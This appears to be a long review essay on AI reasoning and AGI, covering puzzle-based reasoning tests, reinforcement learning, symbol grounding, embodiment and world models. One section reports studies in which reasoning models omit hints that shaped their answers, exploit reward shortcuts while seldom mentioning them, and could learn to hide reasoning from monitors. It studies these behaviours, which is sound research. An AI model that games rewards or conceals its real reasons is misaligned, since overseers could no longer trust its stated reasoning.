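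Alex Lawsen, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. In one of the other puzzles, several pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models had scored zero on versions that cannot be solved. He also objected that the models had to write out every move in the Tower of Hanoi. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, and the models had at most 64,000. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models wrote one correctly.

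Lawsen later explained that he had written his reply with Claude, partly as a joke, and that it contained mistakes. But he was right about the river crossing. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated that test using only solvable puzzles, and the models solved ones with more than 100 pairs. Lawsen's point about length explains less, because the models were already failing the Tower of Hanoi at around eight to ten discs, and ten discs take only 1,023 moves, which would easily have fitted within the models' output limit. The same team found that models still struggled at about eight discs even when they could work through the puzzle in stages.

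A sudden collapse doesn't have to mean that a model has stopped reasoning, however. Suppose it gets each move right with probability 0.999. It then completes n discs without a mistake with probability

0.999^(2ⁿ − 1),

which is 77% for 8 discs, 36% for 10 and 0.03% for 13. A tiny and constant error rate looks like a cliff because each extra disc doubles the number of moves. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without a single error. They gave a small language model the strategy, had it choose one move at a time, and used voting to catch mistakes. People supplied the plan, so the experiment shows only that a model can carry out a long procedure reliably with the right software around it.

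*The Illusion of Thinking* therefore found that the models it tested had a real weakness in carrying out long procedures, but overstated it by including impossible puzzles. Those models are also old, and some newer ones carried out 1,000 steps correctly in Lee's room-swapping test.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Another doubt is whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after such training, giving each many attempts at every problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right.

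The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the untrained ones caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an untrained model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2% before training. After training, it solves A in 95% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 16% to 47.5%. But given 200 attempts at each problem, the untrained model almost certainly solves A and has a 98% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A. Training has concentrated the model on approaches that already worked and made its attempts less varied.

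Yue and colleagues also found that the untrained models already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. This fits the way GRPO works, since a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. By contrast, training on solutions from a stronger model did add abilities.

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than was usual in academic work, on 136,000 problems that included logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the original model was already fairly good, the researchers saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues.

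Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticised the measure because a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, the trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read some of the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For most of these problems, they found at least one valid solution. The disagreement remains open because the two groups used different models and tests, and Wen and colleagues relied on another language model to judge the reasoning.

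Whether a model "could already solve" a problem also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so in principle an untrained model could write out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis if it ran for long enough. If training raises the chance of success from one in a trillion to one in ten, the model has for practical purposes gained an ability. Yue's result is most informative for abilities that appear within a few hundred attempts. It came mostly from models with at most 32 billion weights and fairly short training, although a later version of the paper also included a larger commercial model, Mistral's Magistral-Medium. The result is therefore weak evidence about what longer training has added to the leading models of 2026.

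### Whether written reasoning reveals the real reasons

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models mention what influenced their answers. They gave a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it.

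Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%, and both did so less often on harder questions. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so brevity doesn't fully explain the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a shortcut earned the reward without solving the task. The models came to use the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in most of these settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their answers.

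However, a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, while tracking cups through a long series of swaps requires written steps. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models tasks that were too hard to do without written steps. The models usually revealed what they were doing and needed considerable help to learn to hide it. The experiment by He and colleagues with filler supports the same conclusion.

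Written reasoning can therefore include the calculation that produced an answer but leave out why the model chose that answer. This omission doesn't matter for the Riemann proof, because Lean's kernel checks the argument however Claude found it. But it is a serious problem when someone has to judge advice, a diagnosis or a research plan mainly by the reasons given for it.

### Problems that no program can mark

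The strongest results so far all come from problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. If so, a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

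Some evidence suggests the boundary is not so sharp. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, writing proofs in ordinary English that people then graded. The models had learned to produce arguments that no simple program could grade, although mathematicians agree unusually well about what counts as a proof.

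OpenAI's GDPval test moves further from mathematics, to professional work such as legal briefs and sales reports. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations compare a model's work with another professional's, without being told which is which. In September 2025 the best model matched or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons, and by December OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. But OpenAI chose the tasks and reported the later result itself. The model also gets exact instructions and all the files it needs, which real employers often don't provide.

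Research is harder to judge because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two not-yet-published papers, so the agents couldn't look up the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers reviewed both results and rejected them. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome, so the problem wasn't limited to one company's model.

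Two cases are too few to estimate how often such agents fail. If authors accepted half of all such work, they would still reject two results in a row a quarter of the time. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach to the question. For the Riemann proof, Alpöge chose the approach, and Lean could confirm when the proof was finished. The agents in Kirgis's study, by contrast, had to decide for themselves which experiments would answer the question and whether the results supported their conclusions, and no program could check whether they were right.

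## Whether general intelligence needs a body

Claude did its share of the Riemann proof without a body, but mathematics may be unusual in needing so little contact with the world. Researchers who think general intelligence needs a body give four reasons. Some argue that words can't mean anything to a system that has never perceived what they refer to, and some that only a system that acts in the world can learn common sense efficiently. Others argue that a machine that can't do physical tasks isn't general, or that it won't convince anyone that it is. People often treat these four claims as one, but any of them could be true while the rest are false.

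### Symbols defined by other symbols

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each character she looks up leads only to more characters she doesn't know. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts in roughly this way, but they already knew a first language and what the world was like. Harnad thought a program that manipulates symbols by rules was much worse off, like someone trying to learn a first language from the dictionary alone. In his view, the program's symbols have meaning only for the people who read them, as the words in a book do.

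Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. A person who sees many horses learns which features of their appearance distinguish them from mules and giraffes, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. She learns "stripes" in the same way. She can then learn a new word from a description alone:

zebra = horse & stripes.

Someone who had never seen a zebra could use this to recognise one. On this account, only a basic set of words needs a direct connection to the senses, and the rest can be learned through language.

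Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the distinguishing features. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that he aimed his problem only at symbolic AI, the rule-based programs of the time, so it doesn't automatically apply to language models, which are neural networks. But a model trained only on text is in much the same position as the reader of the dictionary. In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad argues that language models have no such connection to the senses, and suggests that some of their apparent understanding comes from constraints built into language itself that appear only in very large amounts of text.

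Harnad doesn't think training on images is enough either. According to Bakshi's *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), he argues that it merely replaces the Chinese–Chinese dictionary with a Chinese–image one, because the model receives the images as statistical codes and doesn't perceive them. This seems hard to reconcile with his 1990 proposal, in which a network learns what horses look like from sensory input. The eye also turns light into coded signals, so he needs a further reason why receiving a camera's codes isn't perception.

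### The octopus and the bear

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the argument a new form in 2020, in *Climbing towards NLU*. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

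The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how it worked. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, though it may get by with a compliment like those B used to send. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them in self-defence. The octopus can't give a useful reply because it can't connect the words "bear" and "stick" to anything.

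Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they gave the bear problem to GPT-2, its replies were useless. Later models handle questions like this easily, because people have written a great deal about bears, sticks and self-defence. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, so it may have failed only because it had too little text.

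Bender and Koller can reply that a good answer doesn't prove understanding. That is true, but if they rely on it, no test of behaviour could settle the question, and their argument gives no reason to expect language models to fail at anything. They can also reply that the test wasn't sensitive enough, but unless they specify in advance which test would be, they could say this after every success.

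### Chalmers on thinking without senses

Some people argue that language models don't really think, because real thought requires senses and language models have none. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024), a philosopher at New York University, disputes the premise that thought requires senses. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never sensed anything and can't form mental images. He imagines an AI system with no inputs that judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. If such a system is possible, thought doesn't require senses.

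He argues that we can conceive of one without apparent contradiction, and should accept that it is possible unless someone finds a reason why not. He then considers the most likely reasons. One is the theory that concepts are partly made of sensory experience, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Another is the theory that what we think depends on our surroundings. This is plausible for "water", since thinking about water seems to require some connection to actual water, but again not for "two". He finds the same pattern in theories that tie thought to the body or to movement, where the evidence supports the claim that some thoughts depend on such things, but not that all do.

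Chalmers calls his quick arguments "far from conclusive", and being able to imagine something is weak evidence that it could exist. He also thinks that a person born with no senses at all would very probably never learn to think. His conclusion is about what is possible for some kind of mind, so it doesn't show that text alone is a practical way to build one. He doesn't argue that language models think, only that one objection to the idea fails. He leaves other objections standing, such as that they lack consciousness.

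A pure thinker would have a narrow mental life. It could think about logic, numbers, causes and itself, and speculate that something outside it causes its thoughts. It could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", and arguably not "walking" or "dancing". With language, it could learn much more. From sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii", it could come to think about Obama, just as people think about politicians they have only read about. It would use the word "red" knowledgeably without knowing what red looks like.

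This raises the practical question of whether sensing improves performance on tasks that don't involve the senses. Chalmers notes that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 usually scored the same or nearly the same on standardised exams, such as those for law school, with and without image training. He also cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, who found that models trained on text about colours arrange them internally in almost the same pattern as models that also process images. For example, a model that has never processed an image might still place orange between red and yellow. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, adds that researchers still disagree about how much grounding matters to meaning even in people. In her view, if grounded and ungrounded models turn out to represent concepts in the same way, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters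 to them.

### What language leaves out

Qihui Xu and colleagues looked for such differences in a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They took about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two large surveys. In one, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how pleasant or exciting they are. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what each word refers to through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body, and how much they use their hands, feet, mouth, head or torso to deal with it. The researchers gave similar instructions to language models from OpenAI and Google and compared the models' ratings with the human ones.

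The models agreed with people most on qualities unrelated to the senses, less on sensory qualities, and least on those involving movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people's visual ratings. We would expect this pattern if text conveys a flower's pleasantness better than its smell, and the feeling of picking it least well. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see this comparison as a useful way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through their senses and movements.

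But a poor rating can have other causes. A model may contain information about how people use their feet to kick a ball and still convert it poorly into a number from 0 to 5. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) describes a later study by Wu and colleagues in which some further training on human ratings considerably improved the models' performance. If the improvement extends to words that weren't in the training set, the models must already have contained much of the relevant information, since ratings for "kick" contain no information about "knit". Even a lasting gap would show only that the models' concepts differ from people's. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the gap makes a model worse at solving problems.

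People blind from birth offer a different kind of evidence, because they have learned about colour and appearance largely from other people's words. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (2021) observes that they talk much like everyone else and show no obvious lack of concepts, although Aristotle held that nobody can think without mental images. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) cites a study by Marina Bedny and colleagues in which blind and sighted adults gave nearly identical judgements of how similar visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning. It also describes another study in which blind people's brains responded differently to "rainbow" than to an abstract word such as "freedom", so they don't seem to treat a rainbow as just another abstraction. Their response to "rainbow" also differed from their response to "rain",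 which they can feel and hear.

Blind and sighted people's concepts differ in the details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* (2025) summarises an experiment by Judy Kim and colleagues in which blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants and rhinos are bigger than bears and cows, but only sighted participants judged bears to be bigger than cows. In an earlier study by Andrew Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but they didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. So facts people have only heard may play a smaller part in their thinking than facts they see every day.

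How much people learn also depends on the kind of object. According to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* (2026), blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about objects whose colour serves no purpose. Someone who knows why stop signs are red has a reason to remember the colour. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), researchers asked people to act out words without speaking. Blind people produced relatively fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for things that nobody handles, but did not differ for things they can pick up and use. The differences were largest for animals, which most people know mainly by sight.

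These studies are good evidence that people can understand a great deal about things they have never sensed. They are much weaker evidence about a system with no senses, because blind people can touch, hear and move. On Harnad's account, this gives them a large stock of grounded words that they can combine to understand others. A blind woman who has stroked a horse and felt the ridges in corduroy can draw on those experiences when a friend describes a zebra, but a model trained only on text has no such experiences.

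### Learning from the bottom up

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, was more interested in how to build something that works than in what symbols mean. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that AI research was wrong to start with language and reasoning. Life on Earth took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, while writing is only about 5,000 years old. Brooks inferred that moving around, sensing and surviving are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an organism can do those things.

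His robots therefore had no central plan or detailed internal map. One of them, Herbert, wandered around the laboratory's offices collecting empty drinks cans. One part of the system looked for a can and drove Herbert up to it, but didn't signal to the arm that it had found one. The arm started to move whenever the wheels stopped, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. Brooks wanted robots to keep checking the world instead of reasoning about a description of it that might be wrong or out of date.

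Hans Moravec, another roboticist, had similarly written in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is fairly easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so people do these things well without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract thought is recent, and people find it hard because they aren't very good at it.

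Moravec's paradox explains why robots are hard to build, but it doesn't support the claim that reasoning requires a body. If machines can reason well while still struggling to walk through a cluttered room, then reasoning doesn't depend on that physical ability. The history of AI since then also counts against Brooks's advice to start from the bottom, because machines learned to discuss philosophy before they could reliably clear a table. His defenders can answer that these machines learned from text written by people with bodies, and so started with the results of evolution. I think this is a good answer, but it implies that a machine can get those results second-hand.

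Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, bring the case for learning through action up to date. The three researchers, who work at Huawei, call embodied AI the necessary next step towards AGI. They say that an embodied agent needs four components:

- perception, to turn raw signals into information it can use;
- action, both quick reactions and planned steps towards a goal;
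- memory, to keep what happened to it;
- learning, to turn those experiences into new knowledge and skills.

A language model can already handle some of this, but they object that it trains on a fixed collection of text and then stops learning. A robot in a kitchen would see, hear and touch the same cup at once, which would give it matching data that engineers otherwise have to assemble by hand. It could also learn what things are good for by trying them, for example that it can drink from a glass.

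Their main experimental evidence is a study of kittens that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. The researchers raised kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a carousel, where one kitten walked and its movements carried another around in a basket. Both saw much the same things. The kitten that walked developed normal visually guided behaviour, while the one in the basket failed to put out its paws as it approached a surface and did not avoid a steep drop. But the passive kittens recovered after about two days of moving around freely. The study shows that kittens need to move in order to connect sight with movement, which is a long way from showing that reasoning or common sense needs it. Children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle disease, never learn to walk unaided if doctors don't treat it, and they generally have normal intelligence. (They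 can still see, touch and get other people to do things for them.)

Paolo and his colleagues also point out that every known intelligence has a body. But until recently, every known intelligence was also made of living cells, and we can't tell from their observation which of these shared features intelligence needs.

A bigger problem is their definition of a body, which covers anything that perceives, affects and learns from its environment, including a network router that adapts to its traffic. They consider the systems that recommend posts on social media closer to embodiment than language models are, because those systems have a goal and keep learning from their users. They expect that future personal assistants could be embodied "within a symbolic realm". On this definition, a software agent that remembered its work and improved with practice would qualify without a physical body. Their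 argument therefore supports the need for continual learning, which Betker left out of his list of ingredients, much better than it supports the need for robots.

Children nevertheless learn from far fewer words than language models do. They encounter an estimated total of fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. DeepSeek pretrained the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, very roughly 100,000 times as much. A body may be part of the explanation, since a child who drops a cup learns something that a text model has to infer from many descriptions. But children also have brains shaped by evolution and adults who answer their questions. Sight can't account for most of the difference, because blind children learn to talk without it. To measure what a body contributes, researchers would have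 to train otherwise identical systems on equal amounts of text, with and without the chance to act, and compare their common sense.

### From an unconvincing machine to one that isn't general

*The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) argues that AGI requires a body and that only a body will convince people. Its definition of embodiment includes virtual bodies, but its argument is mainly about robots in the real world.

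They first argue that a general system needs a body to be useful, because the application that interests people most is a robot that can do whatever a person can. They consider the objection that steering and motor control belong to robotics and not to AGI, and reply that the same reasoning would also exclude vision and language, leaving only abstract planning. But a definition can include vision and language and still leave out motor control, as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues does. Someone paralysed from the neck down can't make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence. She could tell a helper where the filters are likely to be and what to use if there aren't any. A machine that could do the same in any kitchen would lack only the physical abilities that she lacks.

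Tan and Jaiswal have a better argument about the knowledge such advice requires. A planner can't choose a route for a heavy machine without considering the height of the doorways and the strength of the floor. Language also leaves a lot out. Whether I can eat this banana depends on whose it is, whether I'm allergic to it, whether it's made of wax, and whether it's ripe. People judge ripeness by what happened when somebody ate a banana of that colour. Somebody must therefore have had the experience, but this doesn't show that the machine must have had it, any more than I need to eat a poisonous mushroom to know that I shouldn't.

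Their argument about convincing people has four premises:

- Superhuman performance at a demanding intellectual task, such as chess, is not enough for people to accept a system as AGI.
- Good performance on a wide range of tests of formal knowledge is not enough either.
- Good performance on written tests of common sense would probably convince some people.
- The most convincing demonstration would be a system that keeps learning and performing many everyday tasks in the real world over a long period.

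They conclude that success in the real world is "a truer and more definitive reflection of AGI" than the rest.

The premise about chess is clearly right, since a chess program can only play chess. The premise about formal knowledge was reasonable in 2023, when models with excellent exam results made up facts and did poorly on common sense, but whether it still holds depends on how later models perform. The premise about written tests implies that some people would accept a system without a body. The last premise is a plausible prediction about psychology, because the real world is unpredictable and a model can't have memorised it.

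The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are about observers, not the machine. Suppose engineers make two copies of a model and connect one to a robot, which spends a month cooking and cleaning in strangers' homes. People would find that copy far more convincing, but unless it learned something important during the month, it is no more intelligent than the copy on the server.

Tan and Jaiswal could answer that nobody has an objective test for AGI, so we have to rely on the judgement of informed people. They do say that recognising a system as AGI would probably require a subjective consensus among "thought leaders". If so, it matters that Huang, Brockman and Agüera y Arcas have all said that AGI is here, without waiting for a general-purpose robot. Tan and Jaiswal predicted only that most "discerning" researchers would hold out for one, and anybody can defend that prediction by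 calling researchers who disagree undiscerning.

A weaker version of the argument survives, which treats a robot test as evidence of AGI rather than part of its definition. To use made-up but reasonable numbers, suppose a generally intelligent system would pass a difficult household test only half the time because its hands are clumsy, while a system without general intelligence would pass 1% of the time. A pass would then be 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50 times as likely from the general system, which is strong evidence. A failure would be only about twice as likely (0.99 ÷ 0.5) from the system without general intelligence, so it would be weak evidence until robots have better hands.

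### How much the evidence supports

Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, reaches a similarly limited conclusion in a July 2026 paper that reviews work from AI, anthropology, law and economics. The paper lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, including embodiment. Bakshi accepts, based on evidence from psychology, that the human body shapes human concepts. For example, people talk about understanding as grasping and about quantities as going up. But Bakshi writes that the strong claim, that a system without a body can't achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence".

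Bakshi defends the moderate claim that a body provides cognitive structures a system can't get from language alone. Bakshi argues that current robot models don't provide a clean test of this claim because they learn most of their concepts from internet text and images and only afterwards learn to move, the reverse of the order in which children learn.

The paper keeps an item on its list only if any general intelligence would need it, and it isn't clear how embodiment passes that test if the strong claim lacks evidence. Even the moderate claim may be too strong. Blind people's knowledge of colour shows that language can convey much more about the senses than one might expect, and nobody has shown that the remaining details are impossible to put into words rather than just seldom written down.

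### Superintelligence that can't drive

The dispute became public again in November 2026, after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. NDTV (2026) reported that Elon Musk took it as a sign that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed the world to the "Singularity". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on 22 November that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He pointed out that there were still no level-5 self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere a person could, even though companies have billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training, or to what a cat can do.

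LeCun's reply to Musk is fair. Superintelligence usually means exceeding people at nearly everything, and proving one theorem doesn't establish that, particularly when a mathematician chose the approach and a program could check the result. But LeCun's examples are weaker evidence against the claim that a machine without a body could be generally intelligent.

One reader quoted by NDTV objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training before she gets into a car. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 100,000 hours of seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. This makes the 20 hours much less impressive. But if companies really have even one billion hours of driving data, they still have 10,000 times as much experience as she does, and nearly all of it is about driving. Another reader pointed out that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. They do, but LeCun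 specified level 5, and those cars don't go everywhere.

A stronger reply is that LeCun compares different machines. The version of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis was never trained to drive, and the computers in self-driving cars can't do research mathematics. The slow progress of self-driving cars shows that driving is hard to automate, as Moravec would have predicted, but it doesn't measure how well a language model understands the world. One could test that by having the model guide a novice through repairing an unfamiliar bicycle, using only the novice's descriptions or photographs. If the model failed because it had no idea how a chain behaves, that would support LeCun's argument much better than self-driving cars do.

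The best reply is that people can solve some problems on paper, as Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, pointed out in July 2026. Mathematicians, programmers, lawyers and many engineers work mostly with symbols, and a machine that could do all of their work would be very capable even if it could not do physical tasks. When the work requires hands, other people could often do that part. A model that designs a drug needs people to test it in cells and in patients, as does a chemist who can no longer work at a laboratory bench.

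This reply works only for a machine that is good at the whole range of paper problems, including those with unclear goals and no automatic check, where the agents in Kirgis's study fell short. It also doesn't answer LeCun's point about learning. A teenager becomes a competent driver with very little practice because she can predict how the car, the road and the other drivers will behave. A machine could be very good at proving theorems and still be unable to do the same.

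## Models that predict what happens next in the physical world

Betker and LeCun disagree about how well machines can predict what will happen in the physical world. A world model is a system that learns to predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Betker wrote in *General Intelligence* (2024) that AI researchers had "basically solved" building world models and that larger language models would make them more robust. LeCun thinks world models are what AI is missing. Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) that LeCun explained at a conference in July 2026 why he had left Meta to build them and why he considers language models a dead end.

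Betker and LeCun also differ on what a world model is for. Betker equates it with intuition, which produces quick conclusions. LeCun wants a model that an agent can use while it deliberates, to predict the result of each option. A machine might have good intuitions about cups and still be unable to plan the ten movements needed to get one out of a crowded cupboard.

### Planning with a predictor

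A state is a description of the situation at one moment. A world model f takes the current state s and an action a, and predicts the next state:

ŝ₁ = f(s₀, a₀).

Feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point gives ŝ₂, ŝ₃ and so on. To plan H steps ahead, a program searches for the actions whose predicted outcome costs least. If the cost is the distance from a goal state g, the plan is

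arg min ‖ŝ_H − g‖ over all sequences a₀, …, a_{H−1},

where "arg min" means the sequence that makes the distance smallest.

Suppose a trolley is at rest on a track and must be at rest at the 2-metre mark in three seconds. Its state is its position p and speed v. Each second, the controller changes the speed by a, which can be +1, 0 or −1 m/s, and the trolley moves at the new speed for one second. The world model predicts the new speed as v′ = v + a and the new position as p′ = p + v′. The controller aims to minimise the final distance from the mark plus the final speed.

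| Actions | Predicted positions | Final speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, 0 | 1, 3, 5 | 2 | 5 |
| +1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, +1, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| +1, 0, −1 | 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 27 possible sequences, only the last one in the table has a penalty of zero. The planner selects braking because it gives the best predicted outcome, without any explicit instruction to brake. If the goal moves to the 1-metre mark, the same world model still works, whereas a policy trained only to stop at 2 metres would need more training.

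Longer plans are harder to make. With three choices per second, a 20-second plan has about 3.5 billion possible sequences, and a robot arm has far more than three choices. Many planners therefore use the cross-entropy method, which tries a few hundred random sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones close to them, and repeats. Prediction errors also build up, because each prediction starts from the previous one. To limit this, a robot can carry out only the first action, look at the result and plan again. If the trolley's wheels slip and it moves only 0.8 metres in the first second, the next plan starts from 0.8 metres.

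### The model inside a language model

Any world model that a language model has is learned through predicting text, not programmed in. A language model can usually predict what will happen to a full glass if somebody yanks the tablecloth, and it can plan by describing the likely result of each option and choosing between them. But people rarely write down the exact positions and forces that a robot needs to pick up the glass.

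Researchers have looked for hidden world models in networks trained on board games, where they know the true state of the board. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from Othello games, without showing it the board, and found they could work out the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found signs that such networks use less than the full board. They trained several kinds of network on Othello moves, and each network's top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network seems to have learned little more than it needed to predict the next move. These were small networks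 trained on one game, so the result is only suggestive about language models trained on most of the internet.

### Generating the world as video

Google DeepMind's Genie models predict what a camera would record. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced Genie 3, which turns a written description into a scene that a user can explore. It generates 24 frames per second, computing each one from the earlier frames and the user's latest input. In the terms used above, the earlier frames are the state, the user's input is the action, and the next frame is the prediction. The model can refer to frames from up to a minute earlier, so if a user turns away from a tree and back again, the tree is still there, even though the model builds no separate three-dimensional map.

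Users can move around in the worlds Genie 3 generates and type in events, such as a change in the weather, but an agent in the scene can perform only a limited range of actions itself. The physics is also unreliable, which matters because Google DeepMind wants to train agents in these worlds. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) gives the example of people who appear to walk backwards, and points out that an agent can't learn to behave correctly in the real world from a simulation with the wrong physics.

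The company announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 and opened it to subscribers on 18 November. The new model generates sound and speech, simulates collisions better and lets users change the scene by typing while it runs. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists among its limitations that it supports only "a few minutes" of continuous interaction, and that details and object permanence can drift. (Object permanence means that things continue to exist while nobody is looking at them.)

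Press reports give shorter limits. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) cites an official page that puts continuous control at about one minute, compared with up to three for Genie 3. The figures may measure different things, but all are short for a household robot, which has to expect the milk it put in the fridge at breakfast to be there at lunch.

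### Predicting something simpler than pixels

LeCun objects that most of what a camera records is unpredictable and irrelevant. No model can predict how every leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a robot doesn't need that information to walk past the tree. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. Another network predicts the representation of what comes next, without producing an image. The encoder can make the prediction easier by leaving out the movement of the leaves and keeping the position of the tree.

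The same paper describes two ways of acting. In Mode-1, a policy turns the perceived state directly into an action. In Mode-2, the agent imagines a sequence of actions, uses the world model to predict the outcome, computes its cost, and changes the sequence to reduce that cost, much like the trolley planner. LeCun compares these modes to System 1 and System 2. Because Mode-2 is slow, he suggests using its plans to train the Mode-1 policy, so that the agent can eventually perform a practised skill without planning. Yu and colleagues similarly distilled slow reasoning into immediate answers. But reasoning models such as o1 deliberate by writing text, while LeCun's agent would search through predicted outcomes.

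JEPA models can collapse, meaning that the encoder gives every image the same representation. The predictor is then always right, but the model is useless. To prevent this, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, computed the representations the predictor had to match with a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which training could not directly adjust to make prediction easier.

Meta released V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped develop, in June 2025. The model first trained on more than a million hours of internet video, learning to predict the representations of hidden parts of each clip. This taught it how scenes tend to change, but not how a robot's actions change them. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video paired with records of the arm's movements. The recordings included failures,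 and nobody labelled which attempts had succeeded.

The researchers then tested the model on the same type of arm in two laboratories absent from the training data. They gave the model a photograph of the goal, and a planner searched for the movement whose predicted outcome had the representation closest to the photograph's. They compared the model with Octo, which had learned to imitate recorded robot movements and which they had trained further on the same collection of robot data.

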